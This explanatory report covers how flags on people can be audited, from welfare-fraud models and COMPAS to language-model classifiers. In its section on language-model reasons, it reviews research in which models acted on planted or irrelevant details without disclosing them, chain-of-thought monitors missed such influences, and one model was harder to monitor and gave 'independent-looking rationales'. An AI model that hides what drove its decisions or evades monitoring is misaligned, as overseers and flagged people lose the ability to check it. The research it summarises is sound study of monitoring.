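An agency that finds the models disagree about a person still has to decide what happens to that person. The table compares four policies for people flagged by 20, 13 or 3 of the 20 models.

| Policy | 20 flag | 13 flag (the driver) | 3 flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Flag | Flag | No flag |
| Use one model at random | Flag | 65% chance of a flag | 15% chance of a flag |
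| Use the lowest score | Flag | No flag | No flag |
| Abstain unless 90% agree | Flag | No automated decision | No automated decision |

Averaging the scores is similar to following the majority, but can give a different result. If 13 models estimate the driver's risk at 12% and 7 estimate it at 1%, the majority would flag the driver, but the average is about 8%, below the 10% threshold. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one arbitrary choice, but it hides the disagreement unless the agency reports it separately. Singh and Castillo add that combining models makes a system harder to interpret, and that people often dislike the alternative of choosing between models at random.

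They propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk found by any of the models, and report that this deals with the arbitrariness effectively. The policy gives people the benefit of the doubt, including some who will reoffend. This is a concern for RisCanvi because an outside audit had already found that it missed many reoffenders, although the researchers' new models are more accurate. Adding a model can reduce a person's lowest score but never raise it, so an agency should fix the number of models in advance.

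If the agency does nothing after an abstention, the driver is in the same position as if no model had flagged him. If it sends his case to an employee, the review is useful only if the employee can get information that the models didn't have, for instance by asking the driver for pay records. The workload could also be large. If the models split on 5% of the 10,000 people in the earlier fraud example, staff would have 500 cases to review, compared with the 610 that the single model flagged.

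Many fraud flags already go to an employee. When the models disagree, as they do about the driver, the agency could keep paying him until an employee has checked his case, and tell that employee that 7 of the 20 models would have cleared him.

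## Flags and reasons written by language models

A language model can give two different answers about the same person without retraining, and it can write a plausible reason for either one. Experiments show that these reasons often leave out something that changed the answer. A reviewer may still treat the written reason as the explanation of the flag, because it is easier to read than a list of weights or SHAP values.

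### How a language model classifies a person

Suppose the agency handling the hypothetical claimant's benefits replaces its formula with a language model. The agency's software combines the instructions, the definitions of two categories ("refer" and "do not refer") and her file into one text. Her file includes her notice of a new address, a diary note about the missed appointment, and the tax record that belongs to someone else. The model returns "refer" and adds that her declared income doesn't match tax records and that she recently moved.

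The model produces this answer one word at a time (strictly, one token, which can be part of a word). At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. Suppose that when the model reaches the category, it gives "refer" a probability of 70% and "do not refer" 30%. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how random the choice is. The chance that the software picks "refer" is

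$$\frac{0.7^{1/T}}{0.7^{1/T} + 0.3^{1/T}}$$

The model writes "refer" with a probability of 70% at a temperature of 1 and 84% at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the software takes the most probable word, so it should pick "refer" every time. The 70% is the probability that the model writes a particular word, not the claimant's probability of fraud, and it may have little to do with how often people like her commit fraud.

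Many current models write a long working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The category then depends partly on what that text happens to contain. If the model gives the category first, it writes the reason after choosing the category.

### Flags on accounts at AI companies

AI companies flag their own users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). About 11% of appeals succeeded. In the second half of 2024, it banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, or about 4% of appeals, according to its *Platform Security* (2025).

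Neither percentage is an error rate, because some wrongly banned people never appeal, and someone who runs hundreds of fake accounts has little reason to. The rise from 4% to 11% could mean that wrong bans became more common or that reviewers became more lenient. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the bans began with a language model's judgement. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported country as one of the grounds for a ban, and software can probably detect that without a language model.

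OpenAI estimates whether ChatGPT users are under 18. Its help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals, including the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use the service and the age of the account. A flagged account stays open but gets teen protections, which restrict some content and features. An adult can remove these protections by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI admits that the predictions are imperfect, but the help page doesn't give an error rate or say whether the predictor is a language model. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system has applied teen protections to adults, but not how often.

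This flag is unusually easy to correct because a passport proves the person's age, and nobody has to find out why the system got it wrong. A fraud flag is harder to correct because no document proves that someone is not a fraudster.

Some flags may be hard to notice. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly released model, mentions that the model can refuse more requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. A flagged user might assume that the model refuses the same requests from everyone. The overview doesn't say how many users have this flag or how they can contest it.

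None of the public bodies discussed so far has disclosed using a language model to flag people, and none has published error rates for screening files with one. The evidence on public decisions made with language models comes from experiments. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) asked older language models about immigration decisions and then had them choose between applicants. According to the models' answers, gender should not influence the decision, but their choices slightly favoured women.

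### Why the reason is not a record

The model writes its reason the same way it writes the category, by choosing likely next words. Nothing in this process checks the stated reason against the computation that produced the category. A chain of thought can influence the category, because the model reads that text before writing the rest. But every other passage in the file can influence the category too, even if the chain of thought doesn't mention it.

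In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 two loan applications with identical finances, which differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one and approved the other. The stated reason for the rejection was the debt-to-income ratio, and the stated reason for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion. Either reason would look sensible to a reviewer who saw only one of them.

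Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 92 approvals. In the pairs where the decision changed, 12.4% of its responses cited religion. The researchers counted even a statement that religion was "not a factor" as citing it, so a strict definition does not explain the low figure.

### Planting an influence

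Researchers can measure such omissions by adding something to a prompt that should not affect the answer, checking whether it does, and then looking for it in the model's reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues altered prompts, for example by arranging the correct answers to the sample questions in a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning did not mention the alterations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

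Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so the two earlier figures are not typical of all models. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. A caseworker who receives just the final answer would miss most of them. Young thinks the models suppress the information, but final answers are also much shorter than chains of thought, so they would leave out more anyway.

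*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) describes experiments that are closer to a real case file. In one of the four types of task, seven models rated job applicants, patients, essays and creative writing. The researchers added irrelevant details, such as a patient's remark that Mercury was in retrograde, and kept the ones that significantly changed a model's ratings. A second model, told which detail to look for, then searched the rating model's reasoning for signs of the influence.

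When the prompt told the model to act on the detail and hide it, the second model detected 60–94% of the changed answers, depending on the type of task, because the instruction tended to appear in the reasoning. When the prompt mentioned the detail only in passing, detection fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of the four types of task and by 11 in a third, and hardly changed in the fourth.

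In a task about everyday choices such as booking a flight, Duzan and Stickland also added instructions a developer might use to reduce bias, such as to concentrate on price and timing. Detection fell from 16% to 5%, although the irrelevant details still changed the choices. An agency that tells its model to ignore irrelevant facts could therefore get better-looking reasons but the same decisions.

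How the text reaches the model also matters. An agency's software may fetch case files with a search tool instead of including them in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models text that revealed a person's preferences, such as political views. The models more often followed the preference without recording a decision to do so when the text came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 3 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. Telling the models to name the source of every relevant fact narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. These tests measured how models tailor answers to someone's views, so the gap for fraud flags could be quite different.

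The LessWrong post *LLM CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires* is more encouraging. It reports that 11 models often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but hardly ever did so when the hints required computation. Duzan and Stickland similarly found that detection rose from 12% to 51% when a model had to connect several scattered facts to be influenced. A long calculation from someone's payslips is therefore likely to leave traces in the model's written reasoning, while a foreign surname or clumsy spelling may leave none because it can influence the model without any calculation.

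Recent results suggest that chains of thought are becoming less informative. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because its chain of thought was less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI bases this conclusion largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was also harder to monitor under ordinary conditions, mostly because it writes shorter chains of thought and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty.

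On one set of health questions, the planted influence (apparently a patient's opinion) shifted Astra's answers, while its chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. A model's chain of thought can therefore become less open about such influences while its final answers become more open, so an agency would have to test both.

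### Why the same file can get a different answer

To reproduce a language model's flag, an auditor needs the exact version of the model and everything it was given, not just the model's name and the person's file. The agency's software adds instructions that the claimant and the caseworker may never see, and a supplier may add its own. If the software searches for documents, a later search may return different ones. The supplier can also update a model without changing its name. OpenAI notes in its system card that the scores it shows for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores published at launch. The supplier may eventually withdraw the model, leaving an agency that only rents access with no copy to run.

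Besides the model files and manual rules that any replay needs, the agency has to store:

- the complete text it sent to the model, including all instructions and category definitions;
- every document that a search returned, as it read at the time, and the search query;
- the exact model version, the date and time, and settings such as the temperature, the random seed and the amount of reasoning; and
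- the complete output, with any chain of thought that the supplier provides (for some models this is only a summary).

Even with a perfect record, an auditor may not be able to reproduce the model's answer. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the deliberate randomness, but suppliers process many requests together, and the grouping can slightly change the numbers the model computes. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran the same request 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different texts. With software designed to prevent this, all 1,000 texts were identical, but such software can reduce the number of requests a system handles by about a third.

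Many of those 80 texts may have said much the same thing, so changes of category are a better measure for flags. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often the verdicts of two older models flipped between repeated runs. At a temperature of 1, the rates were 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At a temperature of 0, they fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The rates varied widely between questions. GPT-4.1-mini's verdict never flipped on 22 of the 29 questions, but on one it flipped half the time.

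A language model sometimes gives different verdicts on the same text. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) used one model to label other models' responses. That model labeled identical copies of a response differently for 1 of 643 prompts in one set (0.2%) and 9 of 154 in another (5.8%).

Rewording a language model's instructions can change its classifications more than random variation between runs does. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a model sorted scientific questions into categories. Identical reruns at a temperature of 0 agreed 93–97% of the time, or 0.90–0.95 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning lowered agreement with the original to about 0.7 on the same scale. Replacing the category names with neutral codes while keeping the definitions lowered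 it to about 0.56. An agency that renames a category from "suspicious" to "needs review" may therefore flag different people, even if the definition stays the same.

None of these figures comes from a deployed fraud system. If 5% of classifications changed on a second run, an agency with 10,000 files would get a different answer for about 500 people.

### Tests that don't rely on the reason

A reviewer who can run the model can learn a lot without believing anything it writes. Suppose the claimant's agency runs the model 20 times on each of four versions of her file, with the original instructions and settings.

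| Version of the file | Runs that return "refer" |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 of 20 |
| Without the tax record | 3 of 20 |
| Without the missed appointment | 17 of 20 |
| With a different surname | 18 of 20 |

Rerunning the model on the original input shows how much the flag depended on chance. The model flagged her in 18 of 20 runs, so the flag was fairly stable. If it had flagged her in only 11, the agency could hardly defend the flag as the model's consistent assessment of her file. But stability doesn't show that the flag was correct, since every run used the same wrong tax record. Establishing stability also takes many runs. Even if 10 runs all agree, the chance of a different answer on the next run could plausibly be as high as 26%.

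Removing the tax record lowers the number of referrals from 18 to 3, which is strong evidence that the record influenced this model's answer about her. The difference between 18 and 17 for the missed appointment could easily be chance. A passage may influence the answer even when careful measurement shows no change after its removal, because another passage may contain the same information. If a caseworker's note repeats the income mismatch, for example, the reviewer has to remove both the note and the tax record. Removing a page can also make the file look incomplete, which may itself change the model's answer.

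Swapping the surname tests for an influence that should not exist. With only 20 runs for each surname, the real rates could still differ by almost 20 percentage points, even though both results were 18. A difference would show that the name affects her case, but showing that the model treats a whole group worse requires the same swap in many files. Conversely, the religion effect that Arcuschin and colleagues measured was clear over 2,500 applications but could easily be undetectable in one.

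Large swap tests can mislead too. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five recent models 40,726 requests containing job applications, credit files and emergency cases that differed only in the person's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. The results for ranking job applicants were precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as an earlier study had reported, but those for lending and emergency cases were not.

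Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, about as much as any demographic effect they measured. When they asked models to rank applications side by side that differed only in the name or a hobby, the models always ranked them equally, so a reviewer should submit each version separately. In one part of the study, rewording the instructions seemed to change the racial gap by 0.32, but the two racial groups had accidentally been matched with different applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01. This mistake is easy to make when testing only part of a caseload.

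The remaining test needs no access to the model. The reviewer checks each fact in the written reason against the file. If the reason mentions a second missed appointment and the file records only one, the reason is false and the flag needs a new decision. But the invented fact may not have affected the category, and even a reason that cites only real facts may omit the fact that led to the classification.

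The reason given for flagging the claimant would pass this test, because her file contains a tax record that does not match her declared income. The reviewer would still have to trace that record to its source, as with any other input.

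## What outside auditors can verify

Most of the checks described so far require opening the claimant's file or running the agency's system. Journalists, campaigners and watchdogs usually have much less access. Some have only documents, some have scores and outcomes, some can submit test cases, and a few have had the data, code and model together. Nearly all carry out system audits, which examine how a system treats people in general. Such an audit can show that a kind of flag is unreliable or affects some groups more than others, but it rarely shows whether one person's flag was right.

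### Documents

DWP's advances model shows how much an outsider can learn from documents, because campaigners have spent years obtaining them. In February 2024, DWP wrote an 11-page internal analysis, which the legal charity Public Law Project later obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model referred and in the outcomes of those referrals. But Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* notes that DWP had blacked out which age groups the model was more likely to target wrongly and how it treated different nationalities, so readers could not tell whom the disparities disadvantaged.

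A parliamentary committee then concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The assessment DWP published in July 2025 includes these ratios. "Correct" again means only that staff refused the payment.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
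|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times |
| Reported an illness | Did not | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

An outsider can get more from these figures than DWP did. Let $R$ be the ratio in the third column, $C$ the ratio in the fourth, and $p$ the model's precision for the comparison group, which DWP has not disclosed. The ratio between the two groups' chances of a wrong referral (one that staff then approved) is

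$$R \times \frac{1 - Cp}{1 - p}$$

For non-UK nationals, $C$ is slightly below 1, so the fraction is at least 1 for any $p$. Their requests were therefore at least 2.27 times as likely to be wrongly referred.

DWP rates the result for couples as "good" because they were less likely than single claimants to be referred, and their referrals were also less likely to be correct. This test compares only the directions of the two differences, not their sizes. Couples' referrals were correct so much less often that, if more than about 21% of single claimants' referrals were correct, couples were more likely to be wrongly referred, even though the model referred them less often.

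Nobody outside DWP can tell whether precision is that high. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the model scores almost a million requests a year. DWP staff refuse about 2,300 flagged requests a year. The model's precision is 23% if it flags 1% of a million requests, but less than 5% if it flags 5% of them.

Outside auditors can't use DWP's documents to check what DWP has not measured. Age was the only legally protected characteristic it tested in 2025. For the others, it would have relied on an optional questionnaire, and fewer than 70% of the claimants flagged as high-risk had given usable answers. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told Parliament DWP may in effect have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. DWP also left 17 fields blank in the model's official transparency record. Freedom-of-information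 law lets people challenge an exemption through an enforceable complaints process, but a researcher quoted by Trendall points out that transparency records have no such process.

Official answers can be narrow too. In October 2026, a member of parliament asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. The minister replied that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This is consistent with DWP having the advances model if an advance is different from a claim, or a review from an investigation, but someone who read only the reply could easily conclude that DWP had no such model.

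Sometimes a watchdog sees what the public can't. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which checks that British public bodies respect the post-Brexit rights of EU citizens, visited DWP and saw classified material. In IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it concluded that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model and that the safeguards are effective. It could not publish the evidence. Its finding and the ratio of 2.27 can both be correct, because a model that never uses nationality may use other inputs that differ between nationalities. (Non-UK nationals also include many people from outside the EU.)

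The legal campaign group Foxglove spent three years investigating another DWP algorithm, which it suspected of targeting disabled people, and had hoped to sue. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that caseworkers receive a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases and don't see the scores. Foxglove concludes that, to the best of its knowledge, the algorithm is not causing unfair investigations of disabled people. This conclusion depends on DWP's account of its own process, which no outsider has checked against the cases.

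### Scores and outcomes

An auditor who has people's scores and knows what happened to them can measure errors without the organisation's help. In the best-known example, from 2016, the American newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica used a public-records request to get the scores of people screened in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, matched them to criminal records, and counted who was charged with a new crime within two years. It classed both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

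| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

COMPAS had rated 45% (805 of 1,795) of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the system was biased against Black people.

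Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a score meant about the same thing for Black and white defendants. Among those rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. This is a coarse version of *calibration*, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate regardless of group.

Both sides had done their sums correctly. In the notation of the earlier formula for precision, where $r$ is the base rate, $t$ the share of reoffenders the system catches and $f$ the share of everyone else it wrongly flags, rearranging gives

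$$f = t \times \frac{r}{1 - r} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

Suppose a system has a precision of 60% and catches 65% of reoffenders in each of two groups. If 51% of the first group reoffend, it wrongly flags 45% of those who do not. If 39% of the second group reoffend, it wrongly flags only 28% of those who do not. These base rates are close to those in the Broward County data, so a gap of roughly this size would have appeared there even with equal precision and catch rates. Soon after the dispute, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, published proofs that no imperfect score can equalize precision, catch rates and wrong flags across groups when base rates differ.

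This doesn't settle which standard a court should care about. A defendant who will not reoffend has good reason to care about the 45%, while a judge reading a score wants to know how many people with that score reoffend. The base rates are also open to question, because they count new charges rather than new crimes. If the police watch one group more closely, more of its offences will appear in the data.

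ProPublica could not tell which part of COMPAS produced the racial gap because it did not have the model. The questionnaire behind the score doesn't ask about race, so the gap must have come through other answers. An auditor with only scores and outcomes can look for statistical associations between them, but cannot change one answer and see how the score changes.

### People nobody investigated

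ProPublica had outcomes for people with low COMPAS scores because the police can arrest anyone, whatever their score. But an agency usually learns whether someone committed fraud only by investigating, and it mostly investigates the people it has flagged.

In the earlier example, the agency flagged 610 of 10,000 people. If it investigates only those, it learns that 120 committed fraud and 490 did not. It learns nothing about the other 9,390, who include 80 fraudsters. So the agency can calculate its precision, but neither it nor an auditor using its records can calculate the share of fraudsters it caught.

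Investigating a random sample of unflagged people gives an estimate of how much fraud the system missed. A check of 500 of them would on average find about four fraudsters, which would suggest that the system had missed about 75 in total. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 190, so a precise estimate takes many checks, nearly all of them on honest people. That burden may be too great for intrusive investigations, but it seems reasonable for a quick look at an advance request. DWP sends a random sample of low-risk requests to its staff, partly to monitor missed fraud, but has not published how much they find.

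Missing outcomes can also make groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 people, and 10% of the people in each are cheating. An agency investigates 500 people in the first and 100 in the second, and finds 50 fraudsters in the first and 10 in the second. If it treats everyone else as honest, its records show five times as much fraud in the first neighbourhood. A model trained on those records will direct investigators back to the first neighbourhood.

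Random checks helped outsiders audit a system used by Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan. The agency used machine learning to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming a benefit for staying home with a sick child. A government inspectorate had compared the model's selections with randomly selected cases, and journalists working with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet later analysed the inspectorate's data on claims from 2017. In November 2024 they reported that the system disproportionately targeted marginalised groups, including women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes, according to Computer Weekly. Because some cases had been chosen at random, the journalists could compare errors between groups instead of only counting flags. The agency suspended the system in November 2025.

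In DWP's newest trial, a model helps choose Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites researchers who found that 21% of such reviews identify a payment error. A higher share under the new model would suggest that it chooses cases better than the current method. DWP would have to keep reviewing some claims at random to find out what the model misses.

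### Test cases

Auditors who can submit invented or altered files to a system can find out what its output depends on without seeing the code. Vohra and Ravikiran tested language models this way, using applications that differed only in a name. Auditors can do the same with any scoring system they can submit files to, provided they have some assurance that they are testing the version the organisation uses on real people.

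Such tests usually produce a finding about a group. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes running one on every decision. The auditor divides the inputs into legitimate qualifications and a set $P$ of protected traits, such as sex or race, together with inputs that act as signals of them. For each applicant $x$, the auditor changes the inputs in $P$ to the values of the advantaged group, leaves the rest alone, and computes

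$$\Delta(x) = s(x) - s(x_{P \to 0})$$

where $s$ is the score and $x_{P \to 0}$ the altered file. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the protected inputs changed the decision. This takes two runs per person.

Without access to a commercial hiring system, Barach trained stand-in models on two public datasets, COMPAS and US census data. The census model predicted who had a high income, and Barach treated a positive prediction as getting through to the next stage of hiring. In the census test, altering the protected inputs changed 8.0% of 14,653 decisions. Only 0.9% were rejections that became acceptances, and the rest of the changes were acceptances that became rejections.

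An auditor who has run both files already knows which rejections became acceptances, so a list of those roughly 130 people would include everyone whose rejection depended on protected inputs. It would be strange to search for them by looking at the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts, although the paper emphasises how much time this could save reviewers. That search would find 55% of them, compared with 6% if reviewers picked applicants by group.

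Deciding what belongs in $P$ is harder, and the method gives no way to choose. Suppose recent migrants move house more often than other people, and an auditor tests the invented claimant's flag. If the auditor treats an address change as a signal of migration and sets it to "no", her score falls from 75 to 35 and the flag disappears, so the auditor concludes that a protected trait changed the decision. If the auditor instead treats it as legitimate evidence of fraud risk, it is left as it was, the flag stays, and the auditor finds no problem.

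Inputs outside $P$ can also carry a disparity. In the census test, women's acceptance rate was 7.8% of men's. It rose to 44.9% of men's after Barach reversed every decision that the protected inputs had changed. A large gap remained because education and working hours differ between the sexes in that data.

The accompanying explanations are weaker than the test. One rejected applicant's score rose by 38.1 points when the protected inputs were altered, but the three factors listed in her explanation add up to only 21.5 points. The listed points come from a simplified linear model, so they have the same weakness as the attributions discussed earlier. Barach describes a large shift as a reason for human review, not a legal finding of discrimination, which seems right.

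### Data, code and model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ran successive versions of the welfare model discussed earlier on its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked governments across Europe for the materials behind systems like this. Rotterdam was the only city among dozens to hand over its model, and the process took almost two years. The city refused to release the training data, but it sent a web file with charts of each input and accidentally left the underlying rows of data in the file's code. The rows contained no names or postcodes, and the journalists decided that the public interest justified using them.

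The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The city ranked everyone by score and referred the top 10%. Because the journalists had the model, they could separate the influence of one input from that of everything that tends to accompany it, which ProPublica could not do. They ran two kinds of test on each of the 315 inputs.

In the first, they compared real groups of people and asked whether both had the same chance of a flag:

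$$P(d = 1 \mid G = 1) = P(d = 1 \mid G = 0)$$

Here $d = 1$ means a flag and $G$ is membership of the group. In the second, they made copies of the whole dataset that differed only in the input being tested. For gender, everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other.

The two tests can give very different results. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. When the journalists changed only the number of children, giving everyone one child, that factor fell to 1.09. Most of the excess therefore came from other inputs that go with being a parent, such as the length of a relationship. Language had a larger effect, as a copy of the data in which everyone spoke poor Dutch produced 2.22 times as many flags as one in which everyone spoke it well. Combining several traits produced the largest gap, with a migrant mother more than five times as likely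 to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

Some of the altered records described people who could hardly exist, such as a person over 60 with a very young child. To check whether these unusual combinations or the reuse of training data had distorted their findings, the journalists repeated the tests on artificial data and mostly got similar results. The exact rates are less certain. About 26% of the migrant-mother copy scored above the threshold they had estimated from the training data. The real threshold was probably lower, and nearly 50% scored above their estimate of it.

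Access to the training data also showed why the scores might be unreliable. The model relied heavily on age and gave younger people higher scores, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have contained about 880. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, deliberately or not, compared with 21% of a random sample of recipients. The city's evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. If that means investigations of the people it flagged found violations 50% more often, roughly 31% of those people had broken a rule.

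Lighthouse Reports had the model but never got the outcome for each person. It could show that the model flagged women more often than men, but not whether the flagged women were more often innocent. DWP's published ratios have gaps, but they do give some information about outcomes by group. More access is therefore not always better for answering a given question. ProPublica had no model, but it did have the kind of outcome data that Lighthouse Reports lacked.

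Rotterdam accepted the findings, said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests, and agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. It had already suspended the model in 2021, after changing the model's inputs four times.

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes from the start when it built Smart Check, a system that scored new welfare applications to decide which needed closer investigation. In 2025, MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the team behind the Rotterdam analysis examined the system with the city's cooperation. The model used 15 inputs, none of them gender, age or nationality, and its design let people see how much each input contributed. In early tests, the model still wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others. The developers gave some training cases more weight to correct this, and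 the gap shrank.

The city then piloted the system on live applications in 2023, and the bias reappeared in the other direction, with Dutch nationals and women wrongly flagged more often. The system also did not select cases better than caseworkers did, and the city abandoned it that November.

Even auditors with complete access could not have found this by testing the model on past cases, because the new applicants differed from the people in its training data. The pilot worked as an audit because the city followed up real decisions and had agreed in advance to take the results seriously. It shows that a correction for bias needs testing on new people before anyone relies on it. A single project with 15 inputs doesn't show that fair welfare scoring is impossible.

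### From a group to one person

A flagged person can't learn from any of these findings whether her own flag was wrong. COMPAS rated 2,174 Black defendants in Broward County as higher risk, of whom 805 did not reoffend. ProPublica's result applies equally to all 2,174, so none of them can use it to show that he is one of the 805. Even if an agency flagged every group at the same rate and with the same precision, individual files could still contain errors, such as somebody else's tax record in the invented claimant's file.

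A group finding can still change how likely an error is in a particular case. Suppose auditors examine 100 flags for which the agency's software matched a tax record by name without checking the date of birth, and they find the wrong person's record in 30 of them. If the claimant's flag depends on the same kind of match, there is about a 30% chance of the same error before anyone opens her file. That is too low to cancel her flag, but it easily meets Huang and Grote's lower standard for a review, a serious possibility of error. The same is true for everyone else flagged through such a match, so the agency should review all of these flags, including those of people who never complained.

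The class of flags to reopen should include everyone affected by the fault, not only the group that first drew attention to it. If auditors discovered the problem because migrants complained, reopening only migrants' flags would leave out everyone else whose record was matched by name alone. When auditors find a disparity but not its cause, as with DWP's non-UK nationals, the finding justifies looking for the cause and perhaps pausing referrals in the meantime. It is a much weaker reason to reopen each flag, since DWP's staff upheld referrals of UK and non-UK nationals at nearly the same rate.

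In a few cases, a general finding is enough without examining each person's records. Once an inquiry has shown that the law does not allow debts to be calculated from averaged income, every debt based only on averaging lacks a valid basis. Working out whether a person owed something else would still require their payslips.

### Checking an explanation from the agency

A flagged person may receive an explanation from the agency and nothing else. Sebastian Bordt, Ulrike von Luxburg and colleagues argued in 2022 that explanations of complicated models are poorly suited to this situation because the agency and the person have opposing interests. The agency chooses the tool, its settings and the reference population, and no agreed correct explanation exists to check the result against. The claimant in the earlier example would see only one of the possible shares for her income mismatch (35 points,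 50 points or none). An organisation can also deliberately make a harmful model's explanations look harmless.

A flagged person can check almost nothing with a single explanation. If the agency tells her that it flags everybody with an address change and an income mismatch, her own case fits that rule, but it would also fit many invented ones. To test the rule, she needs to find other people with the same two inputs. If the agency did not flag one of them, the rule is false.

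In 2024, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg studied audits in which an auditor or a group of users pools many decisions, along with the explanations people received, and looks for contradictions. They proved that such an audit can require an enormous number of cases, especially when a model has many inputs. The number depends most on how local the explanations are, meaning how small a share of the population each one covers.

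Explanations that cover few people are hard to check. As a rough calculation, suppose an explanation applies to one person in 10,000 and is wrong for 10% of the people it covers. An auditor would have to see 29 people it covers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one contradiction ($1 - 0.9^{29} \approx 0.95$). If cases arrive at random, that means collecting about 290,000. An explanation with the same error rate that covers a tenth of the population would need only about 290. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users may have no way to tell whether detailed explanations of complicated models are made up.

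These numbers are for an auditor who can't choose the cases. An auditor allowed to submit test files could invent 29 people who fit the explanation and have the model classify them, but the organisation would then have to prove that it had used its real model.

The cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs described earlier let an agency prove that a fixed, secret model produced a particular score. In 2025, Chhavi Yadav and colleagues extended this to explanations with ExpProof, a system that proves an explanation came from running a version of LIME correctly on the committed model. An agency that used it could not invent an explanation, or explain one model while using another to score people.

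An agency could still choose LIME settings that suited it, unless someone else had set them. A regulator could require every agency of a given type to use the same tool, settings and reference population, and to provide a proof with each explanation.

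## What the law entitles a flagged person to know

Many flagged people have a legal right to ask for data, reasons or a description of the procedure, but few can make an agency prove that its explanation is honest. The hypothetical claimant has another person's tax record in her file, so she needs an answer that reveals the record or at least tells her where to look. The table shows how well each of the main rights would help her.

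| Right | Who can ask whom | What the answer contains | Would it reveal the wrong record? |
|---|---|---|---|
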